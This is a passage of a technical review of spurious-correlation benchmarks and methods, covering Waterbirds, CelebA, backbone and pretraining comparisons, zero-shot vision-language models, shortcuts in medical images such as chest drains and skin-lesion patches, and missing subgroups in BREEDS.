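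If 5% of the background labels in Waterbirds were wrong, balancing the four groups by those labels would leave about 75% of each class on its usual background, compared with 95% originally and 50% with correct labels. The mislabelling would undo more than half of the correction. It would not affect methods that balance only the classes or infer groups from a network's errors. Yang and colleagues did not consider mislabelled attributes in SubpopBench, so its rankings don't show how much mislabelling it would take for methods that use attribute labels to lose their lead.

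A second argument for doing without labels is that the listed groups may be the wrong ones. The clusters by background colour in CelebA may reflect a real shortcut that the "male" label does not describe, and group DRO with that label cannot directly correct it.

Inferred groups contain errors, however, and SpRAy was often inaccurate on the rare groups, which matter most. Correct labels also help a lot, as group DRO's gain on MultiNLI showed. The worst-class rule doesn't change this, because it only helps to choose among models that are already trained.

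Even a method that uses no group labels for training or tuning needs them to measure worst-group accuracy on the test set. A user with no labelled groups could apply NCT or SAGE but could not directly check whether worst-group accuracy had improved.

A small set of carefully checked group labels may be the best compromise. DFR needs 182 CelebA images from each of the four groups. The class labels already show who is blond, so only sex would have to be recorded. Finding the 182 blond men in the validation set would mean labeling all 3,056 blond people, and about 400 non-blond people would also need labels. That is roughly 3,500 labels, compared with 162,770 for the training set.

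## How much do the results depend on pretraining and the choice of backbone?

Nearly all published scores on Waterbirds and CelebA come from one backbone, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k, the ImageNet version with about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Using a different backbone can change worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds more than switching from ERM to group DRO does.

### Why nearly everyone uses a ResNet-50

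Sagawa and colleagues started from a pretrained ResNet-50 in 2019, and later researchers kept it so that they could compare their scores with earlier ones. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, still used it for Waterbirds, CelebA and the chest X-rays of CheXpert, to stay consistent with prior work. Their method, MARLA, corrects a network's last layer only along the few feature directions where its errors concentrate. It scored 90.1% on Waterbirds and 82.8% on CelebA without group labels. The ERM scores they compare it with, 69.1% and 57.6%, are identical to those Yang and colleagues published in 2023.

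A shared backbone makes comparisons between methods fairer because differences in pretraining can't explain differences in scores. But it doesn't show how much of each score comes from pretraining, or whether a method that helps a ResNet-50 would also help a stronger network. Methods that refit the last layer depend heavily on the backbone because they can't recover features that it encodes poorly or not at all, a limitation Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge in their own method.

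### A comparison of 78 backbones

Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA and 40 on the satellite images of FMOW. The networks ranged from AlexNet (2012) to large networks from 2022. They trained each one with ERM under the same default settings and measured its average and worst-group accuracy. Then they refitted its last layer on group-balanced validation images, as in DFR, and measured worst-group accuracy again.

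Before the refit, networks with higher average accuracy often did no better on the worst group. On Waterbirds, many networks scored about 20% on the worst group, with little relation to their average accuracy. On CelebA, the highest worst-group score was 51%, from a ResNet-101 with an average accuracy of 95.5%, even though ConvNeXt XLarge, a much larger convolutional network from 2022, averaged 96.2%. Tuning would probably have raised these worst-group scores, since Idrissi and colleagues got 79.7% on CelebA from a tuned ResNet-50 with ERM.

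After the refit, worst-group accuracy increased almost linearly with average accuracy on all three datasets. The larger networks had learned better core features, but ERM's last layer did not reliably use them. The table compares the usual ResNet-50 with the best network on each dataset, both after the refit.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | FMOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.1% | 89.4% | 41.6% |
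| Best backbone | 97.2% | 92.2% | 50.6% |
| Gain (points) | 6.1 | 2.8 | 9.0 |

The second row slightly overstates the strong networks' performance, because it reports the best of many test-set scores. Even so, the gains are larger than the 1 to 2 points that specialized training added to ERM's features after a refit. The best backbone on FMOW was a ConvNeXt Small, but the larger versions would have taken too much computation to test.

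### Waterbirds without training on Waterbirds

Izmailov and colleagues also skipped the ERM stage and fitted only a new last layer to the features of a network that had never trained on Waterbirds. The standard ResNet-50 reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy this way. Fine-tuning it on Waterbirds first raised this to between 91% and 93%, about the same as group DRO. A ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, reached 94.0% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it. (The 97.2% in the table comes from a ConvNeXt Large with a further round of pretraining on ImageNet-1k.)

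The main reason is probably that many of the bird types in Waterbirds are also classes in ImageNet-22k. A network that can already distinguish a mallard from a meadowlark only needs its last layer to group the species into waterbirds and landbirds. This would explain why 532 balanced validation images, fewer than three for each of the 200 species, are enough to train that layer. ImageNet-1k also has some bird classes, including albatross and pelican, so the ordinary ResNet-50 starts with useful features too.

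Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of how well a method learns features, especially with large-scale pretraining. When the backbone already scores 94%, a method that improves the features has very little room to raise the score.

The label errors in Waterbirds strengthen this conclusion. Because three songbird species are mislabelled, a network that recognized every bird would score only about 93% on waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues presumably used the original labels, since they list the original dataset's group sizes. If so, a network with 97.2% worst-group accuracy must have classified more than half of those songbirds as waterbirds. On the uncorrected dataset, part of any improvement above about 93% comes from learning the wrong labels.

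Fine-tuning on the target data mattered more on CelebA, where a ConvNeXt XLarge scored 88.3% without it and the best fine-tuned network scored 92.2%. Fine-tuning also made the recorded sex harder to predict from the features of many of the networks, even though the spurious correlation was present throughout. On Waterbirds and FMOW, fine-tuning did not consistently make the attribute easier or harder to predict.

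### Do vision transformers resist shortcuts better?

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into small patches and, at each layer, lets every patch use information from all the others. A convolutional network such as a ResNet combines neighbouring parts of the image and takes in wider areas only gradually. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, compared the two designs on Waterbirds using ERM, with pretraining on either ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k (also called ImageNet-22k). Their convolutional networks were versions of BiT, a family based on ResNets.

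| | Parameters (millions) | Worst group, ImageNet-1k | Worst group, ImageNet-21k | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, base | 86.1 | 44.6% | 89.3% | 44.7 |
| ViT, small | 21.8 | 46.7% | 85.5% | 38.8 |
| ViT, tiny | 5.6 | 41.8% | 71.7% | 29.9 |
| BiT, ResNet-50, three times as wide | 211 | 60.3% | 80.5% | 20.2 |
| BiT, ResNet-101 | 42.5 | 64.9% | 77.5% | 12.6 |
| BiT, ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 63.5% | 75.1% | 11.6 |

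With the smaller pretraining set, every transformer did worse than every convolutional network. With the larger set, the base and small transformers did better than all three convolutional networks, including one with 211 million parameters. Ghosal and colleagues therefore attribute the better results to combining a transformer with large-scale pretraining. Robustness fell sharply when they restricted each patch to drawing information from nearby patches, which they take as evidence that the architecture matters. They found that transformers still made many errors when few training images contradicted the shortcut.

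They ran a second test, pasting each bird onto both a water and a land background and checking whether a network that classified one version correctly gave the same answer for the other. The base transformer was consistent on 93.9% of pairs and the widest BiT on 92.9%, a gap of one point, compared with nine points between their worst-group scores. The test used all 11,788 photographs in CUB, so about 41% of the pairs showed birds from the training set. That probably raised all the scores and narrowed the differences.

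Izmailov and colleagues dispute that the architecture matters. Their convolutional ConvNeXt Large reached 88.9% on Waterbirds with ERM and no refit, close to the base transformer's 89.3%, which had a standard deviation of about two points. Across all their networks, they saw no qualitative difference between convolutional networks and transformers. For both designs, networks with better average accuracy had better worst-group accuracy after the refit.

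This shows that a transformer is not necessary, but the designs may not be equally efficient, since ConvNeXt Large has more than twice as many parameters as the base transformer. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that their default settings were poor for some transformers, which may have hidden an advantage. Pretraining on more data is the better-supported explanation, since it helped in all six pairs of networks in the table.

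A transformer can also do worse than a ResNet-50. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (June 2026), Roder and Schweighofer reran their Waterbirds experiments with a pretrained ViT in place of the ResNet-50. ERM fell from 74.9% to 63.1%, group DRO from 82.2% to 80.7% and DFR from 90.7% to 87.7%. Their own method, AutoBackSwap, which cuts out the birds and pastes them onto other training backgrounds, fell from 93.0% to 90.8%. They adapted the ResNet-50 settings with a standard recipe and did not retune them, and the ViT's ERM score had a standard deviation of 10 points, so the drop is better evidence about fine-tuning than about transformers in general. The gap between ERM and DFR was larger with the ViT, so the specialized methods were still needed with the newer architecture.

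### Which kind of pretraining helps?

Izmailov and colleagues isolated the effect of pretraining by starting the same ResNet-50 from five different sets of initial weights. One set was random, and another came from supervised training to predict ImageNet's labels. The other three came from self-supervised methods (SimCLR, Barlow Twins and DINO), which train a network without labels to produce similar features for altered copies of the same photograph.

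Supervised pretraining gave the best results, though the self-supervised methods came close. The randomly initialized network was not competitive on Waterbirds or FMOW. It also did worse than the others on CelebA, but by much less. Hair colour is probably easier to learn from scratch than bird anatomy, and CelebA has 34 times as many training images as Waterbirds.

Yang and colleagues also found that supervised pretraining beat self-supervised pretraining in most of their experiments. Worst-group accuracy rose consistently as they moved from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k and then to SWAG, which pretrains on a far larger collection of social-media photographs, using hashtags as labels. Their comparison of ResNets and vision transformers gave mixed results, which fits the view that the architecture matters less than the data. On text, the base version of BERT was already competitive with the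 other language models they tried.

These results don't say why better pretraining should help with rare groups in particular. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, offer a possible explanation in a simplified mathematical model. They assume that a network's features consist of d core features, such as properties of the animal, each multiplied by a list of p numbers that describe the group, such as whether the background is typical. The first number in the list is always 1, so the core features are also available on their own. The last layer then has

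p × d

weights to learn. A strong network that learned about habitats in pretraining can describe a typical background with a short list, while a weaker one needs a longer list. If d is 100, a list of 2 numbers gives 200 weights and a list of 10 gives 1,000. Both networks can represent the right answer, but the strong one needs fewer labelled examples to find it. This difference between strong and weak networks is an assumption of the model, not something Liu and colleagues derive from it.

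Liu and colleagues use the model to study weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong network learns from labels produced by a weaker one. If rare groups make up the same share of both networks' training data, the strong network outperforms its teacher, given enough examples. If the shares differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and the strong network may not beat its teacher even with unlimited examples. Experiments with ten pairs of networks, on Waterbirds and other image datasets, supported the theory. Strong pretraining therefore doesn't guarantee good results when the labels come from a biased source.

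### Vision-language models that never train on the benchmark

Models trained on images and text can classify a picture with no further training, which is called zero-shot classification. Roder and Schweighofer tested three of them. CLIP compares the image with the name of each class and picks the closest match. SAM 3 finds the pixels of a named object, so they used the class whose region covered the largest area as its prediction. They asked Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a 2025 model that reasons in text before answering, whether the picture showed a landbird or a waterbird species and told it to ignore the background.

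On Waterbirds, Qwen3-VL scored 70.6% on the worst group, compared with 38.0% for SAM 3 and 31.5% for CLIP. In the same study, a ResNet-50 trained with ERM scored 74.9%, and one with a refitted last layer scored 90.7%. Qwen3-VL's score dropped significantly without the instruction to ignore the background, so the model relied on the background at least partly by default. A user who didn't suspect this shortcut would have got worse results.

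Some of Qwen3-VL's errors may be due to label errors rather than the background, since a model that correctly calls one of the mislabelled songbirds a landbird is marked wrong. A trained network can learn such label errors, but a zero-shot model can't. They could account for several points of the shortfall but hardly all of it, given how much the prompt mattered. CLIP's score also depends on how well it matches pictures to two class names, so it doesn't show how well a new last layer would do on CLIP's features.

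The results on Spawrious, the set of generated dog pictures, were quite different. The table shows the lowest accuracy on any combination of breed and background in each test set. The ERM and AutoBackSwap scores are for a ResNet-50.

| | One-to-one, easy | One-to-one, medium | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, easy | Many-to-many, medium | Many-to-many, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.1% | 34.5% | 71.7% | 81.1% | 50.7% | 51.3% |
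| AutoBackSwap | 88.9% | 72.5% | 81.4% | 92.6% | 78.0% | 64.3% |
| CLIP | 79.6% | 90.3% | 79.6% | 92.4% | 87.2% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 72.8% | 85.7% | 73.4% | 85.7% | 81.8% | 73.8% |

CLIP failed on Waterbirds but was the best of the zero-shot models on Spawrious, where both CLIP and Qwen3-VL beat ERM on five of the six tasks. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that this is because dogs are very common in the data used to pretrain these models and because the backgrounds in Spawrious have no strong link to the breeds.

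Waterbirds really are more common near water, so a model can learn that shortcut from pretraining on web pictures. The link between bulldogs and deserts, by contrast, exists only in the Spawrious training set, which isn't used to train zero-shot models. Spawrious therefore tests whether CLIP and Qwen3-VL can recognize dog breeds in unusual places, but it gives little evidence of whether they rely on shortcuts of their own. The variation in their scores between tasks must come from the test pictures, some of which may not show the breed the generator was asked for.

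### Which datasets still separate strong models?

After models are refit on balanced data, Waterbirds is close to useless for ranking strong backbones, because label errors account for much of the remaining room for improvement. CelebA also has little room left. The best of 78 backbones beat a ResNet-50 by 2.8 points, which is about five photographs if the worst group is the 180 blond men in the test set. Models still differ widely on both datasets when they have no balanced data to learn from. With ERM alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranged from about 42% to 89% across the 12 networks that Ghosal and colleagues tested. On CelebA, even the best default run in the study by Izmailov and colleagues got barely half of the worst group right.

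FMOW is the clearest example of a dataset that remains hard. Its satellite images look little like ImageNet photographs, so a network has to learn more from the training set, and the best backbone classified only about half the images correctly in the worst region. Some of the errors also come from the years between the training and test images, so better features may not eliminate them.

Networks trained on Spawrious still differ in their scores, and even CLIP could gain 20 points on the benchmark's hardest task. Spurious Vehicles, a new dataset from Roder and Schweighofer, looks even harder for a ResNet-50. It shows four types of vehicle in four generated settings, and ERM scored 9.5% on the worst group. Roder and Schweighofer did not report results on their dataset for larger backbones or zero-shot models, and the contrast between CLIP's scores on Waterbirds and Spawrious suggests that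 a ResNet-50's score is a poor guide to how those models would perform.

Datasets made from ImageNet pose a separate problem for testing pretrained networks. The unseen subtypes in Living17's test set are themselves ImageNet classes. A backbone pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to recognize them, so a high score could come from that pretraining. SpuCoAnimals has the same weakness because its images also come from ImageNet.

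## Do these benchmarks and methods carry over to medical images?

Classifiers for X-rays and skin photographs also learn shortcuts, such as a chest tube or the hospital an image comes from. Methods that work on Waterbirds only partly carry over to these images. In medical benchmarks, the shortcut is often associated with just one of the two classes, some groups have no labels, and one class is usually much rarer than the other. Some of the largest reported gains seem to come from a change in how readily the network predicts the rarer class, with little sign that it relies less on a shortcut.

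### Chest drains in ChestX-ray14

ChestX-ray14 is a public collection of chest X-rays labelled for disease. One label is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* that most of the pneumothorax X-rays show a chest drain. A network can therefore score well by detecting the tube.

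They found that performance on the cases without a drain was far worse than the overall result suggested. Those cases matter most, because a patient with a drain already has a diagnosis and is at much less risk. They call the problem hidden stratification, meaning that a labelled class contains unlabelled subclasses, and a good score on the class hides a bad score on a subclass. In their experiments it arose when a subclass was rare, had subtle visual signs or had less accurate labels, and also when a cue such as a drain was present. However, they considered the failure they found on MURA, a set of bone X-rays, unlikely to matter in practice, because degenerative disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding.

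The drain labels are incomplete. Izmailov and colleagues, who included ChestX-ray14 in their study of learned features, had them only for validation and test images that show pneumothorax. This gave them three groups, which in the validation set contain 10,714 images without pneumothorax, 204 with pneumothorax and no drain, and 300 with both. The training set had no drain labels, so they could not run group DRO or weight the groups, and they compared ERM only with class-weighted ERM.

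Fewer than 5% of the validation images show pneumothorax, so a network could score over 95% accuracy by never reporting it. Researchers therefore score models on this dataset by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. Izmailov and colleagues calculated separate AUCs for pneumothorax with and without a drain, comparing each group with all the images without pneumothorax. They reported the lower of the two as the worst-group AUC.

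The ordinary AUC averages over all pairs of images, so it is a weighted average of these two:

AUC = (n_drain × AUC_drain + n_none × AUC_none) / (n_drain + n_none),

where n_drain and n_none are the numbers of pneumothorax images with and without a drain. Suppose a network had an AUC of 95% on drained cases and 75% on undrained ones (invented figures). With the validation counts above, its overall AUC would be 87%, which gives little hint of how badly it does on untreated patients.

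The pneumothorax labels are also imperfect. According to *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), they come from radiologists' reports and were not checked against each image, and some positive labels belong to X-rays taken after treatment. If a chest drain has already removed most of the air, a network may be able to match the label only by recognizing the drain. The study therefore repeated its main test on SIIM-ACR Pneumothorax, where a radiologist outlined each pneumothorax pixel by pixel.

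### Why a new last layer hardly helped

On Waterbirds, CelebA and FMoW, networks with higher average accuracy also had higher worst-group scores after their last layer was refitted. This pattern did not hold on ChestX-ray14, where Izmailov and colleagues trained 40 networks and found that refitting brought smaller and less consistent gains. They got the best results by refitting on all the validation images without balancing the groups.

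They give two reasons. The refit normally uses images from every combination of class and attribute, and they had no images of healthy patients with a drain. They also saw no reason to make the network ignore drains. If every patient with a drain has a pneumothorax, using the drain doesn't lower accuracy in any group, whereas using the background in Waterbirds does. They wanted better performance on the images without a drain.

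A third reason may be how worst-group AUC is calculated. When undrained pneumothorax cases are the worst group, the AUC measures how well the model ranks them above images without pneumothorax. If neither set of images shows a drain, the features that detect drains add about the same amount to the scores of both, so giving those features less weight barely changes the ranking. The AUC can then improve only if the network gets better at detecting the collapsed lung or makes better use of the features that already show it.

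The empty group may be partly an artefact of labelling, though. Izmailov and colleagues write only that, to the best of their knowledge, there are no healthy patients with a drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that drain annotations weren't available for the images without pneumothorax. Some of these images probably do show a drain, because doctors also use drains to remove fluid from around the lungs and may leave one in after the air has gone. A network that relied on drains would raise false alarms on them. The worst-group AUC would barely reflect these errors, because it pools all the images without pneumothorax into one group.

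### Class balancing and the decision threshold

SubpopBench, the comparison of 20 methods described earlier, includes three sets of chest X-rays. MIMIC-CXR comes from a hospital in Boston and CheXpert from Stanford. For both, Yang and colleagues define the class by whether the X-ray is labeled "No Finding", which they take to mean that the patient has no illness. The attribute combines recorded race (White, Black or Other) with gender, which gives 12 groups. The third set, CXRMultisite, mixes images from the two hospitals.

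Without group labels, balancing the classes raised worst-group accuracy on CheXpert from 41.7% to about 75%, but on MIMIC-CXR no method beat ERM's 68.6% by more than 0.1 points. ERM's AUC was 85.4% on both datasets, so the networks ranked healthy patients above ill ones equally well. The datasets differ mainly in class proportions, with the rarer class making up about 10% of CheXpert (the healthy patients) and about 40% of MIMIC-CXR.

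A network trained in the ordinary way estimates the probability p that an image belongs to the rarer class, and gives that answer when p is above 50%. If training draws both classes equally often, the ideal estimate changes to p′, where

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × (share of the larger class / share of the smaller class).

On CheXpert the last factor is 9, so an image with p = 10% moves to p′ = 50%. Balancing the classes should therefore have about the same effect as keeping the ERM network and lowering its threshold from 50% to 10%. On MIMIC-CXR the factor is only 1.5, which corresponds to a threshold of 40%, so balancing should change the predictions much less.

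A lower threshold raises accuracy in every group of healthy patients and lowers it in every group of ill patients. It does not change the order of the patients' scores, so it does not affect the AUC. The table shows the CheXpert results without group labels. Focal loss gives less weight to images the network already classifies well.

| | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
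| ERM | 88.6% | 41.7% | 85.4% |
| Focal loss | 89.3% | 42.1% | 86.5% |
| ReSample | 79.6% | 74.3% | 86.3% |
| Group DRO | 79.2% | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| CRT | 79.3% | 74.6% | 86.1% |
| DFR | 79.1% | 75.8% | 86.0% |

The four balancing methods gained 33 to 34 points in worst-group accuracy but less than one point in AUC. Focal loss had a slightly higher AUC than any of them but about the same worst-group accuracy as ERM. Most of the gain on CheXpert therefore seems to come from a moved decision threshold. This isn't conclusive, because overall AUC can hide a change in a small group. Separate AUCs for each group of patients, like those for chest drains, would be a better test.

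The new threshold also wrongly clears more ill patients. The average and per-class accuracies imply that, among 1,000 patients of whom 100 are healthy, ERM would correctly clear about 47 healthy patients and wrongly clear about 61 ill ones, while Group DRO would clear about 79 healthy patients and 187 ill ones. A hospital might accept that trade for some uses and not for others, but it could make the same trade by adjusting the threshold of an ERM network, without retraining.

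### Two hospitals in one dataset

CXRMultisite is a pneumonia detection benchmark with a deliberate shortcut, in which 90% of the patients with pneumonia come from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of the healthy patients come from CheXpert. Delzer and Bender describe a similar shortcut in practice, in a pneumonia detector that relied on markers specific to each hospital. The markers were informative because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

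Only about 1.7% of the images in CXRMultisite show pneumonia. Even among the Boston images the share is about 13%, so the best guess from the hospital alone is "no pneumonia" at both sites. When training draws the two classes equally often, 90% of the sampled Boston images show pneumonia, compared with 10% of those from Stanford, which makes the hospital a strong enough cue to determine the best guess.

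The table compares four trained methods with two simple rules, whose scores can be calculated from the proportions above. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, and adjusted accuracy is the mean of those on the four groups.

| | Average accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Adjusted accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: always "healthy" | 98.3% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
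| ERM | 98.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Rule: "pneumonia" if from Boston | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| ReSample | 88.3% | 88.1% | 50.3% | 0.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.2% | 90.4% | 50.2% | 0.0% |
| CRT | 90.4% | 90.2% | 51.2% | 1.1% |

ERM matches the first rule, and the balancing methods come very close to the second. The balanced networks seem to have learned to recognize the hospital and almost nothing about pneumonia that would help when the hospital is a misleading cue. Balanced accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, which someone looking only at that metric might take for a great success.

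These figures come from the detailed results of Yang and colleagues. The summary table in the same paper instead gives worst-group accuracies of 50.1% for ERM and 61.8% for CRT, but the detailed figures are more credible. A network with 98.3% average and 50.0% balanced accuracy on this dataset must be classifying nearly everyone as healthy, so its accuracy on patients with pneumonia must be close to zero. The summary table may use a different measure for this dataset. If so, its 12-point gain for CRT, which is included in SubpopBench's averages, is not a gain in worst-group accuracy.

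MIMICNotes, the set of clinical notes, has the same discrepancy. The summary gives 80.4% for ERM and 83.4% for CRT, while the detailed results give 24.2% and 73.1%. The benefit of class balancing is much larger in the detailed results. But ERM's AUC was slightly higher than CRT's (85.2% against 84.3%), which again suggests that the benefit comes from the threshold.

### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

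The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive contains photographs of skin lesions, which models are usually trained to classify as benign or malignant. Many of the benign lesions have a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, but the malignant ones hardly ever do. A network can therefore learn to treat a patch as evidence that a lesion is benign.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, the 2026 paper on classification trees, includes ISIC among its five benchmarks. It reports AUCs for all the ISIC test images, for only those without a patch, and for a histopathology subset, where the diagnosis presumably rests on tissue under a microscope. The paper takes its group DRO scores of 93.3%, 92.3% and 87.5%, in that order, from earlier work.

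Images with patches inflate the overall AUC of a network that uses the shortcut, because the network easily ranks them below the malignant images. Group DRO lost only one point when these images were left out, so the patches probably contributed little to its score. The larger drop on the histopathology subset is harder to attribute to a shortcut. Doctors mostly biopsy lesions that look suspicious, so the benign lesions in this subset probably look more like cancer.

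Like a chest drain, a patch is a one-sided cue. Its presence points strongly to one class, but a lesion without a patch could easily be either. In Waterbirds, each background points to a different class. This difference may explain why methods that look for a network's mistakes find the relevant group less easily on ISIC. The tree method put most of the landbirds on water and most of the blond men into its "hard" parts, but only 47% of the benign lesions without a patch. A network can classify such a lesion correctly from its appearance because there is no misleading cue to overcome.

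The most dangerous error would be to call a cancer benign because there is a patch beside it, and the archive has hardly any images of cancers with patches to test for this. A high AUC on images without patches doesn't rule out this error. Researchers could paste patches onto photographs of malignant lesions, as Sagawa and colleagues pasted birds onto landscapes, and count how many diagnoses change.

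### When the groups are patient demographics

In Waterbirds, the background has no bearing on what kind of bird is in front of it, so a large accuracy gap between backgrounds is good evidence of a shortcut. In medical images, accuracy can differ by sex, age or race without any shortcut, because a disease may be more common in one group of patients than in another, or more advanced by the time they have an X-ray.

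In the table's invented example, X-rays fall into three types, and the probability of disease for each type is the same in both groups of patients. The groups differ only in how often each type occurs.

| | Probability of disease | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks clear | 5% | 60% | 85% |
| Looks doubtful | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Looks obvious | 90% | 20% | 5% |

The disease affects 29% of group A and 13% of group B. Suppose a classifier outputs the correct probability of disease for every X-ray and reports disease whenever that probability is above 50%, so it reports only the obvious cases. It would detect 62% of the ill patients in group A but only 35% in group B. Its worst-group accuracy would therefore be 35%, even though it gives identical X-rays the same prediction regardless of the patient's group.

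If the classifier also reported disease for the doubtful X-rays, these figures would rise to 90% and 67%, but the share of healthy patients in group A who get a false alarm would rise from 3% to 20%. A method such as group DRO might well make this change, which would score as an improvement in robustness on the benchmark. The missed patients in group B are a problem either way, but removing a shortcut would not help them. They need a classifier that detects early disease better, or a threshold chosen by weighing how harmful each kind of error is.

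This makes the MIMIC-CXR results with group labels hard to interpret. When both the training and the validation images had group labels, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 68.9% for ERM. Worst-group accuracy could have risen because the network learned to read some patients' X-rays better, or only because it balanced its errors differently across the groups, and the metric can't be used to tell which.

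Researchers can test whether a performance gap between groups comes from their mix of cases by balancing that mix. *Slicing Through Bias* tested this for the previously reported gap between male and female patients in pneumothorax detection. It used slice discovery, which searches for subsets of images on which a classifier does unusually well or badly, and found that the share of images with chest drains differed between the good and bad subsets. Drains were also not equally common in men and women. The paper then compared the AUC for the two sexes on CheXpert, with the natural distribution of drains and with drains balanced, over ten random splits of the data.

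The gap between the sexes was significant with the natural distribution (p < 0.001) but not with drains balanced (p > 0.1). The researchers conclude that the drain shortcut causes a large part of the gap. The evidence supports this, although a gap that isn't significant over ten splits may not be zero. Because the shortcut relied on drains, a benchmark with groups based only on sex would have shown the gap but not its cause.

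*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* applies the same idea to models that answer questions about images. The researchers sampled the same combinations of finding and label for every demographic group, so that a difference in the mix of diagnoses would not be mistaken for a difference in how the model treats patients. This matching covers only recorded information, so two patients with the same finding may still differ in how severe it is.

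### Failures that no record describes

The standard audit splits the validation images by recorded attributes. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that this misses many causes of failure, because hospitals usually record a patient's age and sex but not, for example, slight differences in how a machine produced the image. The paper also questions two alternatives. Methods that flag images unlike the training data catch obvious outliers but miss subtle changes in how a scan was made. Clustering a network's features, as some of the group-inference methods do, can also fail, because training encourages the network to discard information that doesn't help with the task. The features may then contain no clear trace of an image property that degrades the result.

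This second objection probably applies more to image quality than to shortcuts. Training does not push a network to discard a chest drain or a hospital's marker that helps predict the label, so clustering could still reveal those. But blur or noise that is equally common in images of healthy and ill patients could make diagnosis unreliable for everyone scanned on an old machine, and neither a demographic audit nor clustered features would necessarily show it.

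## What happens when a group is missing from the training data altogether?

Reweighting can't help a group that has no training examples, because there are no images to give more weight to. Any accuracy on that group has to come from what the model learned from the other groups or in pretraining.

Removing the 56 waterbirds on land from the Waterbirds training set would leave only landbirds on land. A classifier that recognizes the bird in every image could then be right on all 4,739 remaining images, but so could one that calls everything on land a landbird and uses the bird only when the background is water. With both classifiers making no errors, no choice of group weights would favour the first, even though the second would have 0% accuracy on waterbirds on land.

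Balancing the three remaining groups would not remove the shortcut either. Half the birds on water would then be waterbirds, but every bird on land would still be a landbird. In the mixture formula's notation, a method that reweights the training data to match the test data multiplies each group's loss by β_g / α_g, which is undefined when α_g is zero.

A group can be missing because it is a new subtype of a known class, such as Dalmatians for a dog classifier trained only on poodles and terriers. It can also be a new combination of familiar parts. In the Waterbirds example, waterbirds and land backgrounds both appear in training, but never together. New combinations give a method more information to learn from, since it can learn about each part separately.

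### New subtypes in BREEDS

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) tests models on subtypes missing from their training data, using existing ImageNet images. It groups ImageNet's classes into broader "superclasses", such as dogs or bears, and makes the superclass the correct answer. The original classes within each superclass are split at random, half for training and half for testing. In the Living-17 task, for example, models train on sloth bears and American black bears, then are tested on polar bears and brown bears.

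BREEDS calls its setting "subpopulation shift", although none of the test groups appear in training. Yang and colleagues call this case attribute generalization.

ImageNet's classes already belong to WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings whose categories often make little visual sense. Umbrellas and roofs are both "coverings", and the "dog" branch is 25 times the size of the "cat" branch. Santurkar and colleagues edited the hierarchy by hand so that classes with the same parent look alike and categories at the same level are about equally specific. Some odd groupings remain, such as the fruit category in Entity-30, which includes strawberries and pineapples in the training set and corn, acorns and buckeyes in the test set.

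BREEDS: Benchmarks for Subpopulation Shift tested its tasks on people recruited online. Each person saw 20 training images from each of two superclasses, without the superclass names, and then sorted 12 new images into the two groups. People did almost as well on new subtypes as on familiar ones, and on Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error. The best network, a DenseNet-121, did better than people on familiar subtypes but worse on new ones.

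This shows that the superclasses make sense to people, but the comparison with the networks is uneven. Even with the names hidden, someone who sees a sloth bear can still know that a polar bear is also a bear, and the networks had no such knowledge.

The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with ERM on the four tasks. For the last column, the researchers kept the network's features and refitted its last layer on training images of the new subtypes.

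| | Subtypes per superclass | Familiar subtypes | New subtypes | New subtypes, last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 20 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 8 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 4 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 4 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

Accuracy fell by 29 to 46 points. The training and test images come from the same collection, so differences in how people gathered them can't explain the drop.

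The refit recovered between 58% and 81% of the lost accuracy, which suggests the features describe the new subtypes fairly well. The refit needs examples of the missing groups, so it is a diagnostic test rather than a remedy. The recovery figures are slightly optimistic, because Santurkar and colleagues chose the learning rate for the refit by its test accuracy. Networks they trained entirely on the new subtypes did better still, so the features account for part of the loss.

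### What helped with new subtypes

Across six network architectures, from AlexNet to DenseNet-121, those with higher accuracy on subtypes seen in training generally kept a larger share of that accuracy on new subtypes.

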